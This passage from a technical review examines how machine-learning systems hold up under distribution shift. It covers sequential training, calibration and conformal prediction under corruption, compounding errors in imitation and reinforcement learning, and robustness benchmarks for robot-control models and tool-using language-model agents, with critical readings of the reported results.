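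Sequential training can break the link between performance on original and shifted data. In Ruiz and colleagues' robot experiment, only success on altered tasks fell sharply. Miller and colleagues also cite concurrent work in which pretrained models gained accuracy but lost effective robustness as fine-tuning continued. A line fitted to separately trained models is therefore weak evidence of how an update will change a single model.

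Labels for new data often arrive late, so an operator may want to estimate accuracy without them. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that when models' clean and shifted accuracies lie on a line, the rates at which pairs of models agree on clean and shifted data also lie on a line. A tester can therefore use agreement, which needs no labels, to estimate shifted accuracy. But models that rely on the same misleading feature give the same wrong answers. *Accuracy on the Curve* found that agreement is then higher than accuracy would suggest, which could make a failing model look safe. *ODP-Bench* (2025), which compares methods for predicting accuracy under shift, also reports that current methods fail where spurious correlations are strong.

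### The case for synthetic tests

Real change has many causes. When accuracy on yearbook portraits falls, the dataset alone can't show how much of the drop is due to hairstyles, cameras or who attended the schools. In a synthetic test, the tester changes one thing, sets its strength, and compares results on the same images before and after. The test is also easy to repeat after every update and can cover conditions that are rarely photographed, such as frost on a lens during heavy snow.

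*Seq-to-Final* (Ji, Alaa and Sontag, 2024) applies this control to whole sequences. Its benchmark offers six types of change: noise, rotation, a red tint, swapped labels, rotation in a direction that depends on the class, and new subtypes of a class (such as buses among vehicles). Testers can arrange these in any order, and each change is added to the earlier ones. The goal is to do well at the final step, where training data are scarce, so the benchmark doesn't measure forgetting.

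Two of the sequences contain the same three changes and end with the same kind of data. One adds noise, swaps the labels and then rotates the images. The other rotates, adds noise and swaps the labels last. Half of the training examples have the final labels in the first sequence, but only a fifth do in the second. These are the accuracies at the final step, averaged over 12 network designs:

| Training | Labels swapped second | Labels swapped last |
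|---|---|---|
| All 20,000 images together | 51% | 19% |
| Only the 4,000 final images | 54% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning at each step in turn | 59% | 61% |
| Earlier images together, then the output layer, then the whole network | 58% | 64% |

When the labels changed last, training on all the data together did far worse than discarding the old data. The old images were still useful, but only to methods that then adapted to the new labels. This comparison requires changing the order of events, which is impossible with real historical data.

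Ji and colleagues also ran their 16 methods on the yearbook portraits to check whether the synthetic results apply to real change. Their main conclusion held up, since methods that ignored the order of the earlier data again did about as well as those that used it. Other results didn't carry over. One method, which trains a separate but linked set of parameters for each period, was at most six points behind step-by-step fine-tuning on the synthetic sequences. On the portraits it scored 65%, while fine-tuning scored 94%. Training on only the last period scored 82%, so the way the method used older data made it worse on the portraits, a problem that hadn't appeared in the synthetic tests. The portraits had eight periods and the synthetic sequences four, so length may explain part of the difference.

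### When the model has already seen the future

Pretraining can make a benchmark's supposedly new tasks familiar. Galashov, Mitrovic and colleagues (2023), in *Continually Learning Representations at Scale*, took networks pretrained on ImageNet, froze them so that they couldn't forget anything, and trained one simple output layer for each task. The best of these networks scored 79.5% on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, with task labels. The best published continual-learning result they cite was 63.3%, and joint training without pretraining scored 68.8%.

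Galashov and colleagues take this as a sign that the pretraining data overlap with the benchmark. The overlap is complete for Split-ImageNet, which divides the networks' pretraining dataset into tasks. But pretraining doesn't always help. A network trained from scratch did better on a task about the position of simple shapes.

Tests of change over time have the same weakness. A vision model trained on recent web images has probably trained on pictures of 2014 cameras, so the last period of CLEAR no longer tests it on future data. The CLEAR experiment avoided this by pretraining only on unlabelled photographs from before the first labelled period. Accuracy on the next period was still 91.4% with pretraining, compared with 78.8% for the best network trained from scratch, though the pretrained network was also larger. Pretraining can therefore help a great deal even without data from later periods.

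*Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) compared many network designs on portraits, product reviews and research preprints. The designs with the highest accuracy on the period they were trained on degraded fastest. Frozen pretrained networks declined more gradually but started from lower accuracy, so a slower decline doesn't necessarily mean better predictions in later years. The portrait results may also be confounded, because the portraits end in 2013 and some of the pretrained networks, such as DINOv3, are much newer. A classifier trained only on portraits from before 1970 could thus be using features learned from modern photographs. The preprints offer a cleaner test because they run to 2025, after older language models such as RoBERTa were pretrained.

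Newer benchmarks for language models collect test data from after pretraining. *AssayBench* (2026), on predicting the results of gene-editing experiments, trains on experiments published before 2021 and tests on those published after 2021. A language model may have read about many of the test experiments, so the benchmark also includes 19 published after September 2025, which are too few to detect a small drop in performance.

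The tester also has to know when a model's training data end. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates this from a model's answers to questions about dated news events, and allows for several partial cut-offs instead of one. Even a well-dated test can be hard to interpret. Researchers often take a drop in accuracy after the cut-off as a sign that older questions leaked into the training data. *Test of Time* (2025) found no such drop for eight models on 26 months of mathematics and physics questions, but that doesn't rule out leakage. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) cites work by Zhang and Stadie showing that the size of the drop depends on how the benchmark was built.

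These language-model tests use models that have finished training. To test a sequential learner, a tester could start from a pretrained model with a known training cut-off date, train it on monthly batches of data collected after that date, and test each version on the next batch before training on it. Also testing each version on copies of the batches with standard corruptions applied would show whether the versions that lose the most accuracy under corruption also do worst on the next month's data.

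## Does a learner's confidence stay trustworthy under shift?

A car has a reason to slow down or hand over to a person when its vision system is only 55% confident that there is no cyclist ahead, but not when it is 99% confident. A small model can also use its confidence to decide which inputs to pass to a larger one, as *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (Huang, 2026) proposes. These safeguards work only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Training in sequence and corrupted inputs can both worsen calibration, sometimes with little change in accuracy.

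### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. A tester sorts N predictions into bins by confidence, often ten bins, and calculates:

- ECE = Σ (nᵢ / N) · | accuracy in bin i − average confidence in bin i |

Here nᵢ is the number of predictions in bin i. Suppose a model makes 600 predictions at 95% confidence and gets 480 of them right (80%). It makes another 400 at 65% confidence and gets 260 right (65%). The ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0, or 9 points.

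A low ECE doesn't make a model useful. On a balanced ten-class test, a model that gives every class 10% has an ECE of zero. Overconfidence and underconfidence can also cancel within a bin. Suppose a sequential learner is 80% confident on both old and new tasks, but is right 65% of the time on old tasks and 95% on new ones. With equal numbers of each, the combined ECE is zero, although the confidence is off by 15 points on every task. *DATS* (2025) avoids this by calculating ECE separately for each task after each stage of training.

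### Overconfidence on old tasks

In *T-CIL*, Hwang, Kim and Whang (2025) measured ECE in class-incremental learning. They trained networks on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, with 2,000 stored images, and averaged the results over all stages.

| Training method | Accuracy | ECE | ECE with T-CIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 56.5% | 27.7 | 5.7 |
| WA, which also imitates the old network's outputs | 64.3% | 8.9 | 3.9 |
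| Dynamically Expandable Representation | 70.0% | 22.4 | 4.4 |

The most accurate method had 2.5 times the calibration error of WA, so a developer can't choose a well-calibrated learner by accuracy.

The usual correction is temperature scaling, which divides the network's output scores by a number T before converting them to probabilities. With two classes, T = 2 turns a 95% prediction into an 81% one and leaves the predicted class unchanged. Developers choose the T that gives the lowest loss on labelled examples held out from training. A sequential learner may have such examples only for its newest task, on which it is most accurate. The chosen T is then too low for older tasks. Hwang and colleagues found that this bias grew as more tasks arrived.

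Stored images from old tasks are poor calibration data if the network has trained on them, because it classifies nearly all of them correctly. Keeping a quarter of the stored images out of training and using them for calibration avoids this, but it lowered average accuracy from 56.3% to 53.6%.

T-CIL instead alters the stored images until the network makes mistakes on them, then uses the altered images to choose the temperature T. It pushes old-task images towards the most similar class and new-task images towards the least similar one, so the network makes more errors on old tasks, as it does on real test images. On CIFAR-100 with plain replay, ordinary temperature scaling reduced ECE only to 16.3, while T-CIL reduced it to 5.7. With WA on a 200-class dataset, however, T-CIL raised ECE slightly, from 11.0 to 11.4.

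A single temperature can't fit every task if the model is more overconfident on some than on others. Yun, Choi and Han (2026) found in *MT-CC* that after ten tasks, the gap between confidence and accuracy was generally larger on old tasks than on new ones. In the sequential learner, but not in a jointly trained network, overconfidence also grew with the margin between the top two scores, so the most decisive predictions were the most overstated. This would make a rule that trusts only decisive predictions less reliable.

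MT-CC uses a small network to choose between two temperatures for each input. This reduced ECE on CIFAR-100 to 4.5, compared with 6.0 for T-CIL in the same comparison. With a vision transformer that was 91% accurate, ECE was only 6.2 before any correction. Ordinary temperature scaling raised it to 6.4, while MT-CC lowered it to 4.6. Both papers tested on undamaged images, so their results show how sequential training affects confidence but not the added effect of corruption such as fog.

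### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a single answer with a confidence. Coverage is the share of inputs whose set contains the correct answer. To aim for coverage of 1 − α, the basic method:

1. takes n labelled examples that the model hasn't trained on, and gives each the score −ln p, where p is the model's probability for the correct label
2. sorts the scores and uses the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest as a threshold
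3. includes in the set for a new input every label whose score is at or below the threshold

With 99 calibration examples and a 90% target, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Suppose that score is 3.0, which corresponds to a probability of about 5%. If the model gives "no cyclist" 92% and "cyclist" 8%, both are above 5%, so the set contains both labels, which is a reason for the car to drive cautiously.

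Now suppose an update makes the model more decisive, and the same image gets 98% and 2%. The top answer hasn't changed, but "cyclist" is no longer in the set. Over 1,000 test images, the results might be:

| | Before the update | After it, old threshold | After it, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top answer correct | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Correct answer in the set | 900 | 830 | 900 |

Accuracy stays at 80%, but coverage falls to 83%, seven points below the target. Recalculating the threshold restores coverage by including less probable labels, which makes the prediction sets larger. Testers should also report set size, because a set that contains every label always covers the correct one.

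### Coverage after fine-tuning

In *Continual Calibration*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) looked for this effect in language models. They fine-tuned five models from three families (Pythia, Llama-3 and Mistral) on eight sequences of tasks, with a coverage target of 90%. Seven sequences used tasks with a fixed list of answers, such as legal and medical multiple-choice questions. The eighth involved writing code, where the conformal guarantee doesn't apply.

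These are the average losses at the end of the seven sequences, in percentage points:

| Model | Accuracy | Coverage, old threshold | Coverage, refreshed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 7.9 | 20.7 | 1.6 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 6.1 | 17.9 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3 1B | 5.4 | 17.6 | 1.3 |
| Llama-3 8B | 4.0 | 24.6 | 1.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.4 | 22.1 | 1.4 |

In the most extreme case, Llama-3 8B's coverage fell from 92% to 61% on a sequence of language-understanding tasks, while its accuracy fell by three points. Shihab and colleagues report that accuracy took several more updates than coverage to fall by a similar amount.

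Continual-learning methods reduced the loss of accuracy much more than the loss of coverage. On a sequence that mixed several kinds of change, plain fine-tuning of Llama-3 8B lost 8.3 points of accuracy and 33.1 points of coverage. Ten continual-learning methods cut the accuracy loss to between 1.7 and 4.6 points, but coverage still fell by 22.8 to 30.2 points. Replay with a 5% buffer did best on both measures.

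The researchers then tried several ways of recalibrating the fine-tuned model on the same sequence:

| Calibration | Coverage loss |
|---|---|
| Old threshold | 33.1 points |
| One threshold, from the latest task's examples | 12.8 |
| A separate temperature for each task | 11.4 |
| One threshold, from all tasks' examples together | 5.6 |
| A separate threshold for each task, from 200 stored examples | 1.8 |
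| A separate threshold for each task, from 1,000 fresh examples | 1.1 |

Shihab and colleagues say that four calibration methods left a substantial gap, but only three fell well short, because the fourth (the last row) is their upper limit on what recalibration could achieve. A pooled threshold leaves a gap because it guarantees coverage only on the mixture of tasks, so high coverage on one task can offset low coverage on another.

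The repair, calibration replay, stores 200 examples per task and never trains on them. After each update, it runs the new model on these examples and recalculates each task's threshold. With 50 examples per task the loss was 4.8 points, and with 1,000 it was 0.6. The system must know which task an input belongs to in order to choose the right threshold.

The claim that this needs under 1% of the memory of ordinary replay doesn't fit the experiments. Eight tasks need 1,600 calibration examples, while a 1% replay buffer would hold only 800, since each task had 10,000 training examples.

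### How strong is the evidence?

The paper's most striking result is weaker than it looks. After Pythia 1.4B was fine-tuned on movie-review sentiment, its coverage on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 87% to 34%. Its MNLI accuracy changed by only two points, but it started at 30%, and guessing among three labels would score about 33%, so the model had almost no MNLI skill to lose. The model also hadn't trained on MNLI yet, so it wasn't forgetting a learned task. Coverage of 34% is close to the model's accuracy, which suggests that most prediction sets had shrunk to its first choice.

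Accuracy may also have had little room to fall in the rest of that run, because fine-tuning taught Pythia little. Its average accuracy over the six tasks started at 55% and stayed within five points of that throughout.

The same run also conflicts with the summary results. Its average coverage at the end of the sequence was 93%, above the 90% target, but the paper reports an average coverage loss of 15 points over three runs for that model and sequence. It also reports that standard deviations were typically one to three points. Even if coverage above 90% counted as an error, the average miss in this run would be only about 7 points. The general finding is plausible, because an update can change probabilities without changing top answers, but the size of the loss needs checking against the full logs.

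Shihab and colleagues also found that shifts in the distribution of scores explained 89% of the variation in coverage changes, while accuracy changes explained 18%. The 89% follows partly from how coverage is defined. With a fixed threshold, coverage is the share of correct labels whose scores fall below the threshold, so it can't change unless the distribution of those scores does.

### When the image is corrupted

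Corruption can change confidence even if the model stays the same. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, tested 13 models on 849 multiple-choice questions about images, with 19 corruptions at five severities. For each question they compared the model's probabilities on the clean and corrupted image, using two measures:

- ΔS = entropy with the corrupted image − entropy with the clean one, on a scale where maximum entropy is 1
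- ΔC = mismatch with the corrupted image − mismatch with the clean one, where mismatch = | correctness − confidence | and correctness is 1 or 0

A positive ΔS means the model became less decisive, and a positive ΔC means its confidence became a worse guide to whether it was right. If corruption lowers confidence in a right answer from 90% to 60%, the mismatch between confidence and correctness rises from 0.1 to 0.4. If corruption instead raises confidence in a wrong answer from 60% to 90%, the mismatch also rises by 0.3, but the model becomes more decisive. The second case is more dangerous because higher confidence makes the system less likely to request help.

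| Answer on clean image | Answer on corrupted image | Share of cases | ΔS | ΔC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 39.9% | +0.029 | +0.019 |
| Right | Wrong | 12.0% | +0.106 | +0.679 |
| Wrong | Right | 4.8% | +0.012 | −0.516 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 43.2% | +0.012 | −0.006 |

Where corruption turned a right answer into a wrong one, ΔC equals the clean confidence plus the corrupted confidence, minus 1. ΔC averaged 0.68 in these cases, so the two confidences added up to 1.68 on average. Clean confidence cannot exceed 1, so the models' confidence in their new wrong answers averaged at least 0.68, or 68%. At least a fifth of these answers must therefore have had a confidence of 60% or more, and a system that asked for help only when its confidence was below 60% would have missed them.

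Sui and colleagues emphasise that a model can become less confident in an answer without changing it. Where the answer stayed right, confidence did fall, but only by 1.9 points on average.

The researchers chose the 849 questions from 4,000 partly because corruption changed the answers of three small models, so the shares in the table don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use. They also warn that the probabilities aren't fully calibrated and shouldn't be compared between model families.

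These models were fixed, while the calibration studies of sequential learners used ordinary test inputs. To study both effects together, a tester could record ECE and coverage whenever they measure accuracy on clean or corrupted inputs after each task, for the sequential learner and a jointly trained control. Models that adapt during use need the same checks, since adapting by minimising entropy raises confidence whether or not the answer is right.

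### What the guarantee assumes

Conformal prediction guarantees its coverage only if the calibration examples and the new input are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability would be the same in any order. Clear calibration images and a later foggy image are not exchangeable, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Calibration replay corrects for changes in the model, but it can't correct for fog because its stored examples come from the old conditions.

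A model's confidence can become much less trustworthy under shift. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) calibrated five kidney-disease models to a 90% coverage target. Their coverage was 80% to 98% on test patients from the original dataset, but only 21% to 25% on patients from a different dataset used as a stress test.

If only the inputs have changed (covariate shift), weighting the calibration examples to match the new conditions can restore the guarantee in principle. To do this, the tester must know, or estimate very accurately, how much more or less common each kind of input has become. When few calibration examples resemble the new inputs, the method may not have enough relevant data to give an answer. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026), weighted conformal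 prediction gave no answer on up to 76% of points. Weighting also can't correct for a change in the relationship between inputs and outputs (concept shift).

A model that keeps changing is less of a problem if the data are exchangeable. In *Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training*, Cheng, Liang and Barber (2026) score each new example with the current model before training on it, then use these scores to build later prediction sets. They prove that coverage is at least 1 − 2α however the model changes, so a 90% target guarantees at least 80%. Coverage approaches 90% if the scores stabilize. But successive tasks with different classes aren't exchangeable, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the usual continual-learning sequence.

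Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only to average coverage over inputs. If 10% of images are foggy, coverage of 98% on clear images and 18% on foggy ones averages 90%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes that, for arbitrary continuous distributions, no method can guarantee coverage for each input. A tester with enough labelled foggy images can still calibrate and check coverage on them separately.

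### Adjusting the sets during use

Adaptive conformal inference drops the exchangeability assumption and learns from its misses instead. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, update the error level that sets the threshold after every input:

- αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the set missed the correct answer and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which makes later sets larger, and a hit raises it by 0.0005, which makes them smaller. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the long-run error rate approaches 10% for any sequence of data.

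In tests on forecasts of stock-market volatility, a method with a fixed error level failed to maintain coverage for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive method's coverage stayed near 90%. The main comparison used four stocks chosen because the fixed method clearly failed on them, but the adaptive method did well on all 12 stocks examined.

The guarantee takes time to become useful. After T inputs, the average error rate is within (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ) of the target. With the values above and α₁ = 0.1, this bound is 181/T. It allows a deviation of about 18 percentage points after 1,000 inputs and one percentage point after 18,100, which takes about half an hour at ten frames a second.

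Correct long-run coverage also doesn't show that a method is reliable on any particular input. A method that included every possible label for nine of every ten inputs and none for the tenth would achieve exactly 90% coverage without looking at the data. Real methods do better but can still fail on difficult inputs. In simulations for *Online Localized Conformal Prediction* (2026), adaptive conformal inference had reasonable average coverage, but its prediction sets were nearly the same size everywhere, so they missed the true value too often where the data were noisy.

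Enforcing average coverage too tightly can make coverage at each moment worse. An ideal method with a constant 10% chance of missing would average 1,000 misses in 10,000 inputs, with a standard deviation of 30. To stay within a few misses of 1,000, a method would have to deliberately make some prediction sets too large or too small to offset earlier luck. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) prove in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that if the permitted deviation in the average shrinks no faster than 1/√T, where T is the number of inputs, a method can meet the limit and still match ordinary conformal prediction's rate of error on stable data. A tighter limit forces larger errors in moment-to-moment coverage. Adaptive conformal inference with a fixed γ has a limit that shrinks like 1/T, so its coverage keeps fluctuating even when the data are stable.

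The update also requires knowing whether each set contained the correct answer. A stock forecaster finds out the next day, but a car may never receive correct labels for most of its frames. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) studies late labels. If the labels for images of a snowstorm arrive a week after it ends, the method can't use them to correct its sets during the storm.

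## How is robustness tested when the system acts on its surroundings?

If a car's software steers slightly too far left, the next image shows the car nearer the kerb. Such views may be rare in the training data, because the drivers who recorded it mostly stayed in the middle of the lane. The software is then more likely to make another mistake. Researchers call this compounding error, and it causes distribution shift even when the weather, road and camera stay the same. An image classifier doesn't have this problem, because its mistake on one frame doesn't alter the next frame.

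### How errors compound

Suppose a system gets each step right 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and any one error ruins the task. Its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Raising that chance to 90% would require an error rate of about 0.1% per step.

This figure can change a great deal when errors depend on each other. Suppose the system makes no errors on 90% of tasks but errs at 10% of the steps on the rest. Its average error rate is still 1% per step, but it completes about 90% of tasks. The same average could produce any completion rate from 0%, if every run contains exactly one error, to 99%, if all the errors fall in 1% of the runs.

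Recovery matters as much. Suppose an error only puts the system off course, and at each later step it has a fixed chance of getting back:

| Chance of recovery per step | On course after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 0% | 37% |
| 1% | 57% |
| 20% | 95% |

If one error in ten is irreversible, such as a payment to the wrong account, the last figure drops to 87%. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) therefore recommends testing whether systems that act or keep a memory can recover, and measuring the whole run instead of only its result.

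Much of the theory comes from imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. If the system errs in a fraction ε of the situations the expert encounters, the number of mistakes it makes over T steps can grow in proportion to εT², because every step after the first mistake may also be wrong. If ε is 0.1% and the system never recovers from a mistake, the expected number of wrong steps is 4.9 in a run of 100 steps and 18.8 in a run of 200. If mistakes didn't affect later inputs, the expected numbers would be 0.1 and 0.2.

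*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that no algorithm can avoid this squared growth without further assumptions. With continuous actions such as steering angles, the error can grow exponentially, according to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025). These are worst cases, and simple copying often works in practice. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) found that the benchmarks in recent papers were all easy ones, where the learner could reproduce the expert exactly given enough data. Researchers had believed those benchmarks captured compounding errors.

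A standard remedy is DAgger, which *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) tested on steering a car in a racing game. The learner acts, an expert supplies the correct action for each situation it reaches, and the learner retrains with those examples added. Testers similarly need to let the software act and evaluate it in the situations it reaches. A score on recorded footage can't show how it handles them, because the footage contains the situations that a human driver got into.

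### Five places where a shift can start

In reinforcement learning, the learner is called an agent. At each step the surroundings are in a state s, the agent receives an observation o and takes an action a, the surroundings move to a new state s′, and the agent gets a reward r. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, write the probability of one step as:

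- p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o|s) · p(a|s, o) · p(s′|s, a) · p(r|s, a, s′)

Each factor is a possible source of shift. The first applies only at the start of an episode, because later states result from earlier steps.

| Source | What changes | Example for a car |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | Where an episode begins | Trips start on country roads |
| Observation | How a state appears to the agent | Salt covers the lens |
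| Policy implementation | How the trained network produces actions | The company rounds the network's numbers to suit a cheaper chip |
| Dynamics | What follows an action | Ice lengthens braking distances |
| Reward | How the task is scored | The operator starts to penalise hard braking |

Tests with fog, blur and noise mostly cover the second row. A new reward changes an agent's behaviour only if the agent is still learning, but it can change the score of an agent that no longer learns.

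Two shifts can also hide each other. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent starts on the left 70% of the time. Later it starts on the left only 30% of the time, but its camera image is now mirrored. The starting position still appears to be on the left 70% of the time, so a monitor that checks only the inputs would detect no change until the agent moved.

Their central argument is that robustness to one source doesn't establish robustness to another. Part of the evidence comes from published tests of fixed agents. On a simulated robotic hand, two training methods called PIE-G and SGQN lost these shares of their normal performance:

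| Change | PIE-G, easy | PIE-G, hard | SGQN, easy | SGQN, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 24% | 30% | 30% | 64% |
| Camera view | 17% | 81% | 18% | 43% |

A tester who changed only the colours would choose PIE-G, even though it is much worse when the camera moves a lot. The percentages are approximate because the researchers read the normal scores from published graphs.

In another test, noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 cut a simulated running robot's score by 84% when added to its observations and by 34% when added to its actions. This is weaker evidence because the same amount of noise isn't necessarily as severe for actions as it is for observations.

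### Agents that keep learning after the shift

Wibowo and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which three algorithms learned to reach a target on a grid with ten obstacles. After 250 episodes the researchers changed one of the five sources, and the agents went on learning for another 150. The score for each agent is:

- √(Z_final · Z_end) / [1 + (T/H) · (1 − Δ) · (1 − Z_end)]

Z_final is the average success rate after the shift, adjusted towards the average before it, and Z_end is the success rate at the end. T is the time the agent took to reach 90% success, H is the length of the period after the shift, and Δ is the rise from the lowest point to the end. An agent that always succeeds scores 1. These are averages over five runs:

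| Shift | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| New starting side | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| View displaced by one cell | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Outputs rounded | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Obstacles start moving | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| New reward values | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

DQN did best when the obstacles started moving, which was the worst shift for the other two algorithms. Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

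For anyone choosing a system, Z_final has the drawback of favouring agents that did well before the shift, because the score moves towards earlier performance. After the view changed, DQN succeeded 44% of the time and A2C 56%, but both had a Z_final of 0.64.

The measure of immediate harm is also almost uninformative here. It compares the success rates just before and just after the shift, but each rate is a moving average over 50 episodes, so one episode can change it by at most two percentage points. DQN's two-point drop with a new starting side is therefore the largest the measure allows. Success in the first few episodes after the shift, averaged over many runs, would be more useful.

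A control copy trained without the shift is essential. PPO's average success rose slightly after its view changed, from 73% to 76%, probably because it was still learning the original task. But over the whole run, it did worse than a copy whose view hadn't changed.

### A benchmark of robust training methods

In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) put 17 robust reinforcement-learning algorithms and six standard ones into a common library. They trained the agents, froze them, and tested them under 273 shift configurations, with five training runs per algorithm and 20 episodes per condition. The main comparison covered 14 of the robust algorithms and all six standard ones, with scores scaled between fixed reference values for each task.

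The robust algorithms scored 10.3 points higher on average in the mildest quarter of shifts, but only 5.1 points higher in the harshest quarter, where both groups did much worse. Some of the lead may come from the underlying algorithms, since the two groups were built on different mixes of them.

Some methods also did well under shifts they were not designed for. DR-SAC, which varies physical conditions such as friction during training, did best under both changed dynamics and delayed actions. ATLA-SA-PPO, which trains against an adversary that disturbs its observations, did best under both observation and action shifts. Among methods that learn from a fixed dataset, the best performer varied from shift to shift.

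Delays cut a simulated hopping robot's score by about two-thirds, while moving the goal cut a pushing robot's score by about a quarter. When Chen and colleagues combined several shifts, the two strongest algorithms scored less than half as much as they normally did.

A system can also perform a task well while behaving unsafely. On a drawer-opening task, SPiDR-PPO and DR-PPO both reached 99.6% performance, but SPiDR-PPO stayed within the safety budget for the robot's joints in 84% of episodes, while DR-PPO never did.

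The benchmark also includes a pretrained model that controls a robot from camera images. At the highest levels tested, the model kept 95% of its normal performance under altered gravity but only 33% under image blur. A brightness change altered the images seven times as much as the blur did but barely reduced performance. How much an image changes is therefore a poor measure of how severe a shift is for the robot.

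### Changes before and during the task

A cup may be in an unusual place when a robot starts work, or someone may move it while the robot is reaching for it. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) separates these cases, with 22 static shifts, set before the robot starts and then kept fixed, and 20 runtime shifts, which begin during the task. It tests 17 robot-control models on eight simulated tasks, using the developers' released versions without further training.

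Here are five of the models, with average success rates:

| Model | No shift | Static shifts | Runtime shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 68.7% | 81.8% |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 76.9% |
| π0.5 | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| OpenVLA | 64.6% | 33.9% | 36.4% |

Across all 17 models, success rates fell by an average of 32 points under static shifts and 26.5 under runtime shifts. FastWAM did better than π0.5 on the original tasks but worse under both kinds of shift. One static fault in how the robot carried out actions left 15 of the 17 models with success rates of 5% or less.

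Testing one kind of shift can't replace testing the other, even when the change is similar. LingBot-VA succeeded 57% of the time when the target location for an object was changed before the task began, compared with 29% when it moved during the task. Camera changes had the opposite pattern, with 6% success for a static change and 61% for a runtime one. A camera change during the task may do less harm because the robot has already finished part of the task.

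To test whether models used new information, the researchers kept showing them the last image from before the change. For OpenVLA-OFT, live images raised the success rate by about 51 percentage points in normal conditions but by only 5 when the target object moved. The smaller gain is partly a floor effect, since the model succeeded only 5% of the time when the object moved, even with live images.

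Some combinations of shifts hurt performance far more than each shift did alone. The π0.5 model scored 70.0% under one static shift and 92.5% under another, but 12.5% under both. If the two shifts had caused failures independently, it would have scored about 65%.

This may be a fault in the test. All five models scored between 9% and 13% on that combination and on two others that shared one of its shifts. A model that always succeeded on one of the eight tasks and always failed on the other seven would score 12.5%, so the combinations may have made seven tasks impossible. The researchers reviewed 1,648 altered tasks by hand, but that review probably didn't include the combinations, because 42 single shifts on 40 tasks would already give 1,680. Having a person control the robot in the combined conditions would show whether the tasks are still possible.

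The recovery results are also hard to interpret. Pausing the robot after a runtime shift raised success by 19 to 28 percentage points for four of the five models tested. With the pause, Cosmos Policy's success rate was 98.2%, slightly higher than its 97.5% with no shift. A pause can't put a moved object back, so perhaps many of the disturbances ended while the robot waited. Replaying the actions from an undisturbed run lowered success by 17 to 41 points.

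Fine-tuning π0.5 on ten demonstrations for each of eight other tasks, covering five kinds of change, raised average success under those changes from 47.9% to 70.1% on the test tasks. More than two-thirds of the gain came from tests with obstacles in the robot's path, where success rose from 20% to 96%. Since the training covered the same kinds of change as the test, the gain doesn't show how the model would handle others.

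### Language-model agents that use tools

A language-model agent uses tools such as a web browser or a customer database over many steps. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 fixed models released up to mid-2026 on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times, and measured how consistently an agent succeeded or failed:

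- consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds

Two agents with 80% accuracy can differ in consistency. An agent that solves the same 80% of tasks in every run has a consistency of 1, while one that solves each task in four out of five runs has a consistency of 0.36. Consistency has to be read alongside accuracy, because an agent that always fails also scores 1.

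Consistency was low across all the models, and overall reliability had improved only slightly over two years despite large gains in accuracy. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) cites earlier work in which agents took 2.0 to 4.2 different sequences of actions per ten runs, and agents that varied more were more likely to fail.

Rabanser and colleagues also reworded the instructions in five ways, gave tools a 20% chance of failing, and changed details such as date formats. Their robustness score is accuracy under the change divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. Most models scored close to 1 for tool faults and format changes, but the drop in accuracy from rewording varied widely between models. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested two older models and found that altering the tasks reduced success from 96.9% to 88.1%.

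A tool that returns a wrong answer in the right format may be harder to handle than one that returns an error. *When Tools Fail* (2026) includes such wrong answers, whose mistakes should be obvious to a careful reader. Three models succeeded on only 22% to 27% of tasks on average, and a prompt warning them about failures added one to six points. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) also introduces five kinds of tool fault, but checks that the correct answer remains recoverable. Without that check, a failure might mean only that the task had become impossible.

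Errors compound here too, because an agent reads its own earlier output. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that agents repeated or built on earlier mistakes in 20%, 48% and 33% of failures on three benchmarks, although judging individual steps on such tasks is subjective.

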